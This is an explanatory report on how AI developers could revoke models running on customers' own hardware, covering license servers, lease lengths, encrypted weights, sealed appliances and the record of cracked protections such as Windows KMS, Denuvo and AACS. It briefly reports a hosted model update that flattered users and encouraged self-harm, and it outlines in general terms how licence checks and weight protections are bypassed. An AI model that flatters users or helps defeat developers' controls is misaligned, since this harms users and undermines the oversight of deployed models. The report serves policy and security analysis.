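# Revoking the use of AI models that run on customers' hardware

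## What a developer must be able to stop, and what the customer can do about it

Developers of large AI models let customers use them in two ways. Usually the developer or a partner cloud company runs the model on its own servers, and the customer sends questions over the internet and receives answers. A self-hosted model instead runs on machines that the customer owns or controls. Revocation means ending a customer's ability to run a model that the developer previously allowed it to run. A developer may want to do this because the customer has stopped paying or broken the terms of use, because a law requires it, or because the model turns out to have a dangerous fault.

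The subject has become more pressing because the strongest commercial models have begun to move into customers' buildings. Until December 2026, Anthropic's Claude models ran only on Anthropic's or cloud providers' servers, according to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026). That month Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced that companies could run Claude in their own data centers, and Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports the same option for OpenAI's models. Much of the demand comes from firms that are not allowed to send their data elsewhere. For example, an executive of the Turkish bank Akbank says in the Infobae article that local rules require banks to keep systems and data inside the country. A Dell survey, which NVIDIA reported from a Dell conference in May 2026, put the share of AI workloads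 run outside the cloud at 67%. That figure is probably less reliable because Dell sells servers for such workloads.

### What it takes to run a model

A trained model consists of a modest amount of code and a very long list of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model gives good answers, and afterwards they hold everything the model has learned. To run the model, a computer copies the weights from disk into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), combines them with a numerical form of the user's prompt, and produces the answer one word fragment at a time. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that prompts, weights and intermediate results all pass through GPU memory.

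To run a model, the customer needs the weights, the code and enough memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits (half a byte) each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. ITPro's *Dell Technologies unveils massive expansion to Dell AI Factory with Nvidia* (2026) describes a Dell workstation with 496 gigabytes of processor memory and 252 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for a model of that size. The customer needs nothing from the developer while the model runs, and the processor does the same multiplications with or without a license.

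This is why a developer can switch off a hosted model, whose customers have only ever received its answers, but cannot switch off a delivered one by the same means. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights. Hosting also lets a developer drop particular customers. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

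### Keys, signatures and an insurer's license

Developers who want to keep some control over a model after delivering it rely on two tools from cryptography. Encryption uses a key, a secret number too long to guess, to turn a file into apparent noise that only someone with the key can restore exactly. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the message since.

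A hypothetical insurer licenses a model to read claims and runs it on four servers in its own data center. The developer sends the encrypted weights, the key, and a digitally signed license file that permits use on four servers until 31 December. If someone at the insurer edits the date, the signature no longer matches, and the software that loads the model stops with an error.

The encryption and the signature both have gaps. Encryption covers the weights only while they are on a disk or traveling over a network. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes how a prompt loses that protection the moment a model processes it. The weights lose it too, because ordinary hardware needs them in readable form to do the arithmetic. The signature proves that the developer once gave permission, not that the permission still stands. If the developer revokes the license in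 June, the file on the insurer's disk still has a December date and a valid signature. The insurer's administrators can also replace the program that checks the signature, because it runs on the insurer's own machines.

### The forms of delivery

Public download leaves the developer with the least control. Anyone can download the weights, and Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially disable any filters that come with them. The developer can take down the file it published, but people keep the copies they already have. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month.

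A licensed software package, like the insurer's, goes to a known customer under a contract. The developer knows whom to write to or sue, and it can build in a check that contacts its servers. But many customers who want such packages work on networks that block those connections. Poolside, which sells models for use inside the customer's own boundary, describes air-gapped networks (those with no outside connection) as the norm in defense, intelligence and similar fields.

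A developer can ship its model encrypted for approved hardware and hold back the key. In the design that NVIDIA publishes for model vendors, the weights arrive fully encrypted. The customer's machine produces evidence of its hardware and software, and a key-release service checks that evidence before the workload can read the weights, inside memory that the processor shields even from the machine's administrator. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, says the vendor "retains exclusive control of model weights" on the customer's premises, but this is a design goal, and the tooling is uneven. OPAQUE, a security company, released an open specification in September 2026 for locking weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips, as Pogorelec (2026) noted in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

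A locked appliance goes further, since the customer receives a sealed machine with the model inside. Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, began offering Google's Gemini in this form in April 2026, on a Dell server with eight GPUs. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the protections in an interview in *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The model stays in volatile memory, which empties when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the machine, it shuts down and records a marker, and the owner has to send it back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Customers get new versions of the model over a private connection or, if they never connect, by exchanging the whole server.

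Under AWS's on-premises offer for Claude, the customer supplies space and electricity, and AWS supplies the chips, network and storage. AWS also deploys, operates and manages the system, according to Wheatley (2026) in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*. Anthropic's main way to stop the model is therefore through AWS. This gives Anthropic less control than it would have in its own data center, because the customer controls physical access to the site and could presumably keep AWS's engineers out during a dispute.

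These forms are listed in order of how well the developer guards the weights. The order sometimes reverses for how quickly the developer can stop the model. A sealed appliance with no network connection guards the weights much better than the insurer's package does, but the insurer's package is easier to turn off if it checks in with the developer every day. The trap Driggers described goes off when somebody tampers, not when Google decides to stop the model.

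### New starts, running instances and copies

When the developer decides in June that the insurer must stop, it has three separate things to deal with.

New starts are the easiest to stop. Each time a server loads the model, whether after a reboot or because the insurer has added a machine, the software needs a key, a valid license or an answer from the developer's server. A developer that controls any of these can prevent the start by withholding it. The insurer's developer has already handed over both the key and a license that runs to December, so it controls none of them.

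Running instances are harder to stop. A server that has loaded the weights holds them in readable form and no longer needs the key, so withholding the key has no effect until the next restart, which can be months away. To stop a running instance, the developer needs a check that repeats while the model works and ends the program if the check fails, or somebody has to cut the power. Blocking new starts still reduces the number of running instances over time, because machines crash and administrators reboot them to install security updates. An insurer that reboots monthly would lose the model within about a month, but it could keep the model longer by putting off reboots.

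The developer must also deal with every usable copy of the package. The insurer has one on each of its four servers, a backup at a second site, and one that an engineer left on a test machine. If only the developer holds the key to the encrypted copies, it can make thousands of them unusable by destroying that key. A copy of the unencrypted weights works without a key or license, so the developer cannot disable it later.

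The appliance's volatile memory ties the three together, because cutting the power ends the running instance and erases the readable copy. Driggers did not say how a machine that never connects gets its model back after a power failure. If the appliance keeps an encrypted copy and can unlock it by itself, the customer can restart it in a few minutes. If it needs a fresh delivery, Google can refuse one after every power cut.

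### Four customer situations

How far any of this works depends on what the customer does. There are four cases to keep apart:

- The customer complies. It reads the notice, shuts the model down and deletes its copies, as well as it can find them.
- The customer is offline or unreachable. Its machines have no outside connection, by design or because of a fault, and the order to stop does not get through. Google sells Gemini for this setting: Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, describes a fully disconnected version on hardware that Google supplies.
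- The customer refuses but does not attack the protection. It ignores the letters, keeps the servers on, blocks their traffic to the developer and postpones updates. These are all things an ordinary administrator can do without breaking anything.
- The customer, or a thief on its premises, attacks the protection. That means altering the software or hardware that enforces the license, feeding it false data, or pulling the weights out.

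The developer can't tell an unreachable customer from one that refuses to comply, because neither sends back a signal. Any allowance for honest customers with bad connections therefore also helps those that refuse. A refusing customer can keep one installation running, but a customer whose attack succeeds can run the weights anywhere.

Customers can also act earlier, when they choose what to buy, and some regard a working off switch as a defect. In early 2026 the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the government labeled the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries (Gulf News, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*). Part of the government's case was that Anthropic might tamper with its tools in wartime. Thiyagu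 Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered in a court filing that the company "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working" (*Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). In April Anthropic told the appeals court that it loses access once the military has deployed the model and that there is no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). Anthropic had every reason to say so, since having no switch was its best defense. Still, the power that would let a developer stop a dangerous deployment is the same power this customer cited as a reason not to trust its supplier.

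### Two measures

Two numbers make it possible to compare mechanisms. Time to stop is the time from the decision to revoke until the model no longer runs. The share of copies reached is the fraction of usable copies that the revocation removes or makes useless.

Suppose the insurer complies. The developer decides to revoke at nine on a Monday morning, and the administrator has stopped all four servers by eleven, so the time to stop is two hours. She has wiped their disks by noon, and the backup system overwrites its copy the following Sunday. Revocation has reached four of the six copies (67%) by Monday noon and five (83%) by Sunday night. It never reaches the sixth, on the engineer's test machine, because nobody remembers it. The time to stop depends on the slowest server. If one server had kept running until Friday, the time to stop would have been four days.

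Two hours is optimistic for a customer that depends on the model. ASIS International reported an estimate that removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems would take at least three months, even though the customer itself wanted the model gone. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into models and check that the replacements worked as the military expected. A developer that needs a model stopped within days, for instance because of a safety fault, therefore cannot rely on the customer's goodwill alone and may also have to offer a replacement.

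The share of copies reached has its own weakness, because the developer rarely knows how many copies exist. The insurer's inventory lists four servers and a backup. Working from that list, the developer would find all five copies gone and record a complete revocation, even though the engineer's copy was still on its disk.

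## Making the software ask a license server for permission

The insurer's developer could do nothing in June because its permission was a file that expired in December. The usual remedy is a license server, a service that the software contacts for permission before or while it runs. Vendors of engineering and graphics software have used license servers for decades, and model vendors can use them too. The example in this section is NVIDIA's licensing system, which mainly covers virtual GPUs. These let several virtual machines (VMs, simulated computers running on one physical server) share a graphics processor, and customers can run AI models in such VMs.

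### The license file

A license file lists what the customer may do, and the developer signs it to protect the list against editing. It usually gives the customer's name, the product, the number of machines and the dates. For example, the file for one of NVIDIA's network-management products has a type (evaluation, permanent or subscription), an issue date and an expiry date, according to NVIDIA's *NMX Manager (NMX-M) Documentation*.

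With only those fields, the insurer could copy its file to a fifth server without anyone noticing. Many vendors therefore bind the file to a machine. NVIDIA does this for VMs that have no network connection and calls it node-locked licensing. The customer's administrator enters the MAC address of each VM (the number that identifies its network adapter), picks the products, and downloads one file per VM. The license takes the expiry date of the purchased product, which the administrator can't change. The file must be installed within one year by default, but the administrator can extend this deadline to as late as 31 December 2105. The deadline no longer applies once the file is installed.

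A MAC address is a weak identifier because on a VM it is just a setting. NVIDIA has a special mode for pools of virtual desktops that reuse the same addresses. Binding to a MAC address prevents careless copying but probably not much more.

As with the insurer's license, software using a node-locked file never asks for permission again, so the developer has no request to refuse before the end date. An administrator can forcibly release a node-locked license on the server, but NVIDIA offers this for VMs that have crashed and left their license marked as in use. The release corrects the server's records but can't reach a machine with no network connection.

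### Checkout and renewal

Under a networked license, a VM contacts the license server when it boots and identifies itself with a token, a small file that the administrator copied onto it earlier. If the customer's purchased pool has an unused license, the server grants a lease, which is permission that expires at a set time unless the VM renews it. The VM returns the license when it shuts down. A customer with 100 licenses can therefore own 300 VMs as long as no more than 100 run at once, though NVIDIA lets the server lend up to ten more licenses for a limited time when all 100 are in use.

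A developer would revoke access through the lease, not the token, which works more like an address than a permission. NVIDIA makes the token valid for 12 years by default, and a VM that has accepted it can keep using it for the rest of the VM's life.

In NVIDIA's example, a VM with a one-day lease and a renewal period of 20% tries to renew every 4.8 hours. If an attempt fails because the connection is down, the VM has 19.2 hours left to renew before its license expires. If the insurer's model had worked on the same terms and the developer had stopped granting renewals at 9:00 on Monday morning, each of the four servers would have stopped between 4:12 and 9:00 on Tuesday morning, whether or not anyone at the insurer had read the letter.

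Vendors choose very different lease lengths. Luk (2021), who writes a blog for system administrators, reported that an NVIDIA client could request a lease of 10 minutes to seven days, with a default of one day. That default looks out of date, because according to NVIDIA's *Licenses remain checked out when VMs are forcibly powered off*, the license of a VM shut down this way now stays marked as in use for seven days. GE's on-premises license server grants leases of 7 to 54 days, with a default of 21 (*Modifying Lease Expiry Period*).

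Within these limits, the customer chooses the lease length in NVIDIA's system. Its administrator sets a default, a minimum and a maximum on the license server, and can also switch on offline leases, which let a VM keep its license while it is powered off. These options are sensible for a customer managing its own licenses, but a developer that wanted to use leases for revocation would have to remove them. NVIDIA does keep one safeguard. Its *NLS client fails to acquire a license* explains that a VM can't obtain a license if its clock and the server's differ by more than ten minutes.

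### What happens without a license

When the check fails, the software can stop, run badly, or only issue a warning. The loader in the insurer's package stops with an error. NVIDIA's network-management product sends a notification every 24 hours, from shortly before the license expires until someone updates the license.

NVIDIA gradually degrades virtual GPUs that have no license. A VM that boots without one runs at full speed for 20 minutes. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, which covers an older release, the driver (the software that operates the GPU) then caps graphics at 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's software layer for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours, the cap falls to 3 frames per second and CUDA stops working. Most AI models on NVIDIA hardware run through CUDA, so a model in that VM would stop too.

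The current rules for VMs that do AI work are stricter at the start. According to NVIDIA's *Licensing*, an unlicensed VM's compute performance falls to an idle level after the first 20 minutes and returns to full speed as soon as the VM obtains a license. A VM that had a license and then lost contact with the server keeps its full capability for seven days by default. This extra time after a failed renewal is called a grace period. Vendors grant it because a failed renewal usually has an innocent cause, such as a broken cable or a misconfigured firewall, and an insurer that lost its claims system for such a reason would be unlikely to buy again.

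Degradation suits a vendor that wants to be paid, because the customer notices the problem and can fix it within minutes. It works less well for a safety revocation, because a model with a dangerous fault still gives dangerous answers when it runs slowly. A developer worried about that would want an outright refusal.

### Whose server answers

NVIDIA runs one version of the license server in the cloud and offers another that customers install in their own data centers. It presents the choice as a matter of the customer's IT policy. The cloud version needs no on-site equipment and almost no setup, and customers whose rules forbid hosting licenses in the cloud can install the other.

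The choice affects how quickly NVIDIA can cut off a customer. The server on the customer's premises is, in NVIDIA's words, "fully disconnected" from NVIDIA's licensing website. The customer's administrator downloads a file with the purchased licenses and uploads it to the server by hand, and from then on the server grants leases without contacting NVIDIA. Since version 3.4 of the system, that file has been valid for three years from the download. If NVIDIA decided in the first month to cut the customer off, the server could keep renewing leases for almost three years, unless the licenses in the file ended sooner.

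| Arrangement | Who grants permission | How long a licensed machine can keep going after NVIDIA decides to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's cloud server | NVIDIA | About seven days by default |
| Server on the customer's premises | The customer's own server | Until the license file runs out, up to three years |
| Node-locked file | Nobody, after installation | Until the product's expiry date |
| License agreement only | Nobody | Indefinitely, unless the customer complies |

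The first row is the only one in which a customer that refuses to comply gains nothing by blocking traffic to NVIDIA's server, since the lease runs out anyway. The developer doesn't have to find out whether the customer is unreachable or refusing to comply, because losing contact with the server ends the permission in both cases. But air-gapped customers can't use this arrangement. They need an on-site server or node-locked files, so a license server takes longest to stop the customers with the strongest reason to host a model themselves.

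The situation in the last row is common. NVIDIA lists deployments in which only the license agreement, and no software, enforces the license, including some that run directly on a physical machine without a VM ("bare metal"). In these cases the machine never checks out a license, but NVIDIA's status tool still reports the product as licensed.

The same gap exists in AI Enterprise, NVIDIA's suite of software for running AI. NVIDIA requires the license system only for the suite's virtual-GPU drivers. Rafay, which sells software for managing GPU infrastructure, confirms that nothing in the software enforces the AI Enterprise license on bare metal, although customers need a license to download restricted packages and get support. An individual package could still contain its own check. Some customers also hold a perpetual license, which NVIDIA says allows them to use the software indefinitely,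 so no expiry date would stop them.

### A decision made on the customer's machine

Even if the developer runs the license server itself, signs every answer and sets the lease to one hour, a program on the insurer's machine still receives the answer and either loads the weights or stops. The insurer's administrators can alter that program, just as they could when it only read a license file, or point it at an imitation license server.

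If the weights are stored unencrypted on the disk, the customer can avoid the license check without defeating it. Weights are a data file, and the code for common model designs is public, so the customer can load the file in other software that has no license check. Shorter leases and stronger signatures don't prevent this.

A license check protects software much better than it protects data that other software can read. NVIDIA's virtual GPU product has its check in the driver that shares one GPU among several VMs, so a customer who discards the driver loses the feature they are paying for. But a customer can discard a model vendor's loading program and lose very little, because the valuable part is the file of weights.

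A vendor can narrow the gap by encrypting the weights and having its loader fetch the key only after the license check succeeds. Other software then can't use the file on the disk. This protection fails if the customer copies the decrypted weights from memory while the model runs.

Most firms probably don't do any of this. An insurer that ran a model without a license would be breaking its contract, could be sued by the supplier, and would lose updates and support. Several employees would know, and any of them might tell an auditor. NVIDIA's own practice is consistent with this, since it relies on the agreement alone for many deployments. Even where its software does check, the check can be partial. One type of virtual GPU serves several users at once, and the agreement requires a license for each concurrent user, but the software enforces only one. This is weak evidence, though, because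 NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips and can afford some unlicensed use of its software, whereas a company that sells only the model can't.

The reply also applies to firms in ordinary times, when paying for a renewal is cheaper and safer than cheating. An insurer told to stop using a model within a week, with thousands of claims waiting and no replacement ready, has far more reason to keep running it than it had when it signed the contract. I expect compliance to fall in these cases, and a thief who has taken the weights never had a reason to comply.

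### What the check does achieve

A license server helps most clearly with copies that nobody is hiding, such as the forgotten one on the engineer's test machine. If the loader there needs a daily lease, the copy stops within a day of the last renewal, even if nobody remembers it. The developer may also discover the machine earlier, because it appears among the license server's clients. For a customer that complies, revocation therefore reaches a larger share of the copies with little effort.

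Developers and customers can also use these records to track usage. NVIDIA's server keeps a history showing each lease's client, product, and start and end times, which an administrator can export as a spreadsheet file. A developer that charges by the machine can use such a history for billing, and a customer can check whether it is paying for licenses it doesn't use. Many vendors run license servers mainly for this purpose and drop them when their business changes. When NVIDIA made Omniverse, its 3D simulation software, free in May 2026, it told customers they no longer needed the license server (NVIDIA's *License Server Overview (Legacy)*).

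A refused renewal also makes a breach harder to excuse. If the license exists only on paper, a customer can claim that it overlooked the end date, and the status tool that shows "licensed" regardless would support the claim. If the software stops and the model is soon running again in a different program, the customer must have acted deliberately. The developer still has to prove this, and an imitation server or a second program on an isolated network leaves no trace at the developer's end.

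Licensing records are weaker proof if the customer holds them, as it does when the license server is on its premises. The administrator of an on-site NVIDIA server decides how many days of lease history to keep and can delete older entries, and the server automatically erases the whole history when its disk is nearly full. The VM's log of licensing events is a plain text file on the VM (NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting*). A developer that may need to show a court when it refused a renewal, and which machines had asked for one, should therefore log the requests on its own server.

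## How license checks and copy protection have held up against crackers

An insurer that altered its loader or set up an imitation license server would be doing what crackers (people who remove or bypass software protection) have done to commercial products for decades. Windows, PC games and film discs have all depended on some form of license check, and their history gives a rough idea of how long a check lasts once skilled people want to defeat it.

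Vendors judge protection by whether it stops unlicensed copies from ever working or delays them until the product has earned most of its money. A game publisher may be content with a crack that appears a year after release, because by then few people are still buying the game at full price.

### Windows volume activation

Companies with many computers activate Windows through their own Key Management Service (KMS) server instead of activating each copy with Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Implementing KMS Activation*, a computer renews its activation every seven days and can run for 180 days without reaching a server, or 210 with the grace period. Microsoft chose these long periods so that traveling laptops would keep working.

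Microsoft introduced its Key Management Service (KMS) with Windows Vista in November 2006. A genuine KMS server requires at least 25 computers on a company's network, so Microsoft did not intend it for home users. Within weeks, on 8 December, *Pirates Spoof Vista's Enterprise Activation* (Keizer, 2006) reported that several pirate websites were offering a fake KMS server that activated counterfeit copies.

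A company whose genuine KMS key leaks can have Microsoft block the key from further activations, according to Microsoft's *Volume Activation 2.0 Frequently Asked Questions*. The block does not affect a fake server that never contacts Microsoft.

Updates have given Microsoft more power over copies already in use. Massgrave, a project that publishes unofficial activation tools, offered a method called KMS38 that needed no server. It extended activation from the usual 180 days to 19 January 2038, and it stopped working with the Windows update of November 2025, according to Neowin's *Microsoft axes popular free Windows 11/10 KMS activation hack*. DragonSlayer101's *Your pirated copy of Windows might have just stopped working* notes that computers activated this way could install every official update, so many of them probably installed the one that closed the loophole. A computer that skipped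 the update presumably stayed activated but kept the security holes that the update fixed.

In July 2026 Microsoft announced that KMS servers will have to prove their identity with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the motherboard. The requirement takes effect with the next long-term release of Windows Server, for which Microsoft has given no date. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11* (2026) explains why pirated Windows will keep working, contrary to some reports. The new check applies to a company's server, but the common emulator runs a fake server on the user's own computer, which approves the activation request without anything checking for a TPM.

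Many people want such tools, but using them is risky. South Korean police accused a Lithuanian man of hiding malware in copies of one activator, KMSAuto. The malware infected about 2.8 million systems and redirected victims' cryptocurrency payments, according to *Lithuanian suspect arrested over KMSAuto malware that infected 2.8M systems* (Paganini, 2025).

### Engineering software and NVIDIA's license server

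There is much less public information about engineering software. Many of its vendors buy their license manager from a supplier such as Flexera. Neither the vendors nor the firms that run cracked copies have much reason to publish when a version was cracked, so it is hard to say how long the protection on any version lasted.

NVIDIA also used a Flexera server before it built its current system, and it retired the old server by dropping support for it from new drivers. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Client fails to aquire license after driver upgrade. ESXI Host, Ubuntu Client*, a user found that his virtual machine could no longer get a license after a driver update. The reply was that the R470 driver branch was the last to support the Flexera server. Customers could keep using the old server if they stayed on the old drivers, but this user couldn't because he needed a newer version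 of CUDA.

For the current system, volunteers also distribute a free, unofficial program that answers license requests in place of NVIDIA's server and needs only 256 megabytes of memory. A virtual machine that gets its lease from this program never contacts NVIDIA, so NVIDIA can't cut it off by refusing to renew the lease.

NVIDIA can change what new software requires from a license server. According to NVIDIA's *Delegated License Service Release Notes*, machines with driver version 18.0 or later, or AI Enterprise 6.0 or later, cannot get a license from a server older than version 3.4. NVIDIA describes this as a compatibility issue and urges customers to upgrade. An imitation of an older server would presumably fail too, until someone updated it. Machines with older drivers would keep working as before.

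### Denuvo and the value of a few weeks

Game publishers have bought the Denuvo protection system since 2014, when it appeared in *FIFA 15*. Its checks sit inside the game's own code. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, it also ties a game to a player's hardware, limits activations and periodically contacts Denuvo's servers. Crackers had to find and disable the checks in each game separately, which could take months.

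William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill estimated what this delay was worth by studying 86 Denuvo games on Steam between 2014 and 2022. He treated the time crackers took to break each game as random, so that he could compare sales before and after a crack. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, a crack in the first week cost a publisher about 20% of the game's revenue, and a crack after six weeks cost about 5%. After twelve weeks a crack made practically no difference, according to Heise's *Games*, and Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove the protection at very little cost.

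Steam does not publish sales, so Volckmann's estimate relies on figures inferred from user reviews and player counts. The timing of cracks may also bias the estimate, since crackers probably work first on the games that most people want. Still, the loss falls steeply the later a crack appears, as one would expect for a product that sells mostly at launch.

The delay shrank sharply in early 2026. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reports that pirates released *Resident Evil Requiem* within hours of its launch, and *Crimson Desert* and other new games on their first day. These releases leave Denuvo in the game but use a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system, to give its checks false answers. The game then behaves as if its protection were intact. This takes much less work than a conventional crack. Later that year, Maruccia reported in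 *Denuvo may have reached the end* that every known Denuvo game, apart from some virtual-reality titles, was open to a crack or a bypass. His evidence was a list kept by the piracy community, whose members may exaggerate their successes. But Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, told TorrentFreak that it was preparing updated versions of the affected games, which suggests that it takes the bypasses seriously.

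New versions can protect later games and later copies of the same game, but not pirated copies that people have already downloaded. HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates as Hackers Crack Denuvo in All Single-Player Games* repeats a social media account's claim that some games would have to check in online every 14 days. This would amount to a two-week lease and would inconvenience paying players who are often offline. A bypass that already supplies false answers might be able to fake this check too.

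In September 2026, Irdeto also sued over cracks for 26 games by a person known as Voices38, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Maruccia had described Voices38 as reportedly the only developer still removing Denuvo completely from new games. Ten days after VGC's report, DenuvOwO, the team behind many of the hypervisor bypasses, announced that it was giving up. Sobiraj's *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (2026) connects this with Irdeto's request for a court order to reveal who Voices38 is. If the team stays away, the lawsuit may have slowed new bypasses more than any technical change did, although the bypasses already in circulation still work.

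### Blu-ray discs and streaming video

DVD encryption gave every player of the same model the same keys, so the film studios could not revoke a key without disabling every player of that model. Crackers defeated the encryption completely in 1999, so the industry designed the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), used on the next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, to allow keys to be revoked. An AACS player uses secret device keys to unlock the key to the film on a disc. If a device key leaks, the licensing authority can change new discs so that the leaked key no longer opens them.

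Keeping a player offline does not protect it from revocation. Schneier's *AACS Cracked?* noted that the revocation arrives on the discs themselves, so a cracked player fails as soon as its owner buys a new film. AACS thereby solved the problem of customers who cannot or will not connect, which defeats most license servers.

The first use of the system went badly for the studios. Cracks for individual discs appeared around the end of 2006, and the first player key leaked in late February 2007. The new discs were due on 22 May. Much of the delay came from the industry's own contracts, which gave player manufacturers a right to 90 days' notice before the authority revoked their keys, according to *AACS Updated, Broken Again*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A few customers received their discs early and confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked.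 On 17 May, before the official release, an Antiguan company called SlySoft updated its copying program to open the new discs as well. It had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until the authority had revoked all the others. The authority could identify that player and revoke its key too, but it would have to wait another 90 days.

A revoked key still opens every disc made before the revocation, and a newly extracted key opens all the discs then on sale. Revocation also affected paying customers. Fox News (2015) reports that in the 2007 revocation, new discs instructed older versions of the playback software for PCs not to play them until the user installed a free patch. Stand-alone players were unaffected because nobody had reported a problem with their security.

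Streaming services can revoke access more effectively than disc makers because they deliver the key to a film when somebody presses play. They can refuse a compromised device at its next request, for old films as well as new ones. But they can't recall a film that somebody has already decrypted and saved.

### Putting a number on delay

None of these systems provided permanent protection, and only Denuvo, before 2026, clearly provided delay:

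| Protection | How long it held | What the vendor could do afterwards | Effect on copies already working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows volume activation | A few weeks | Block leaked keys, close loopholes by update | Ends some activations, if the computer takes the update |
| NVIDIA's license server | Not publicly dated | Make new drivers demand a newer server | None while the old driver stays |
| Denuvo, 2014–2025 | Often weeks or months | Strengthen protection of later games | None |
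| Denuvo, 2026 | Hours for some new games | Promise updated versions, sue | None |
| AACS discs | Months at first; the first revocation failed before its release date | Lock new discs against leaked keys | None for existing discs |

CITP's *AACS*, another post in the series on film discs, proposes a model of how much delay is worth. It starts from the extra revenue that perfect protection would bring compared with no protection at all. This revenue is highest when a disc comes out and then declines exponentially. Let L be the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting rate, and let C be the average time that attackers need to compromise another player. If attackers and studios both play as well as they can, the studios keep a share of the extra revenue of roughly

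C / (C + L).

The same formula can be derived for a single product with one crack. If the crack arrives at time T, the vendor has by then collected the fraction 1 − e^(−T/L) of the extra revenue. Suppose the crack is equally likely to arrive on any day, with an average wait of C. The average of e^(−T/L) is L/(C + L), so the vendor collects C/(C + L) of the extra revenue on average.

CITP had no good data for either number but guessed that C would be a matter of weeks and L a matter of months. If C were three weeks and L three months (13 weeks), the studios would keep 3/16, or about 19%. Volckmann's results allow a rough estimate of L for games. The loss from a crack fell from 20% to 5% in about six weeks, which corresponds to an L of about four weeks. At that rate, the loss after twelve weeks would be about 1%, in line with his finding that a crack then hardly matters. Protection that held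 for twelve weeks on average would save three quarters of what perfect protection could save, while protection that held for a day would save about 3%.

A reader of CITP's post objected that the formula puts the value of a broken protection at zero, though the studios plainly still valued the DVD's broken encryption. The formula leaves out the trouble of using an unlicensed copy. Users of the Denuvo bypasses, for example, have to switch off almost all of Windows's low-level security and install a hypervisor from strangers. Some people who would have played an ordinary cracked copy will buy the game instead, so the loss from a first-day bypass is probably smaller than Volckmann's 20%.

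### What changes when the product is an AI model

The vendors with some power over copies already in use had customers who kept needing something new. Windows users want security updates, film buyers want this month's films, and NVIDIA's customers need drivers for newer software. The insurer's model, by contrast, will read claims as well next year as it does now without any new files, as long as the claims look much the same. The developer could withhold its next version from the insurer, much as AACS stops revoked players from playing new discs, but the insurer would still have the version it already uses.

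Model weights are also easier to separate from their copy protection than a game is, because a file of weights can't contain protective checks. Denuvo hid its checks throughout a game's code, and a cracker had to remove them one game at a time while keeping the rest of the game working.

Several differences favor the AI developer. One is that a cracked game runs on a computer the player already owns, whereas the largest models need an expensive workstation or server. This limits how many outsiders can use a leaked copy of a large model, but it does little to stop a customer who refuses to give up the model, because that customer bought the hardware to run it. Smaller models run on much cheaper machines, so the developer has less of an advantage with them.

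The developer also knows its licensees' names from their contracts, whereas Irdeto had to ask a court to find out who Voices38 was. Games attract crackers because they have large audiences, and one person's crack can serve hundreds of thousands of players. A model package with thirty corporate licensees would attract far fewer volunteers, though a competitor or a government might pay someone to crack it. An insurer also has more to lose than an individual gamer. Its security staff would be unlikely to approve an unofficial hypervisor on servers that hold customers' medical claims, especially if they remembered the malware in KMSAuto.

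Models also lose commercial value as developers release better ones. If that value falls fast, delay could be enough for a developer whose main worry is unpaid use. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's value falls with an L of six months and that defeating its protection takes a year on average. If the insurer starts work on the day it learns of the revocation, then by the formula the developer protects 12/18, or 67%, of the value remaining at that point.

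But a customer can start work on a bypass as soon as the model is delivered, which may be long before the developer revokes it. Crackers usually start on a game the day it goes on sale. If the insurer started on delivery and the developer revoked six months later, the chance that a bypass already existed would be about 39%, and the share protected would fall to 40%. SlySoft prepared in much the same way with its spare key. Most firms probably wouldn't, because it costs money and looks bad if anyone finds out. But a customer has reason to prepare if it expects a dispute with its supplier, for example because their governments are on poor terms.

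C is close to zero for a package whose weights are stored unencrypted on disk. The formula is useful only when the weights are encrypted and hard to extract.

How long protection delays crackers is a poor measure of its value when a developer revokes a model for safety reasons. A model that helps people make dangerous weapons stays dangerous after sales fall and better models come out. The developer cares how soon customers stop using it, and a customer with a working bypass can continue indefinitely. Protection is still useful if it holds long enough for the developer to identify the customers who refuse to stop and take them to court.

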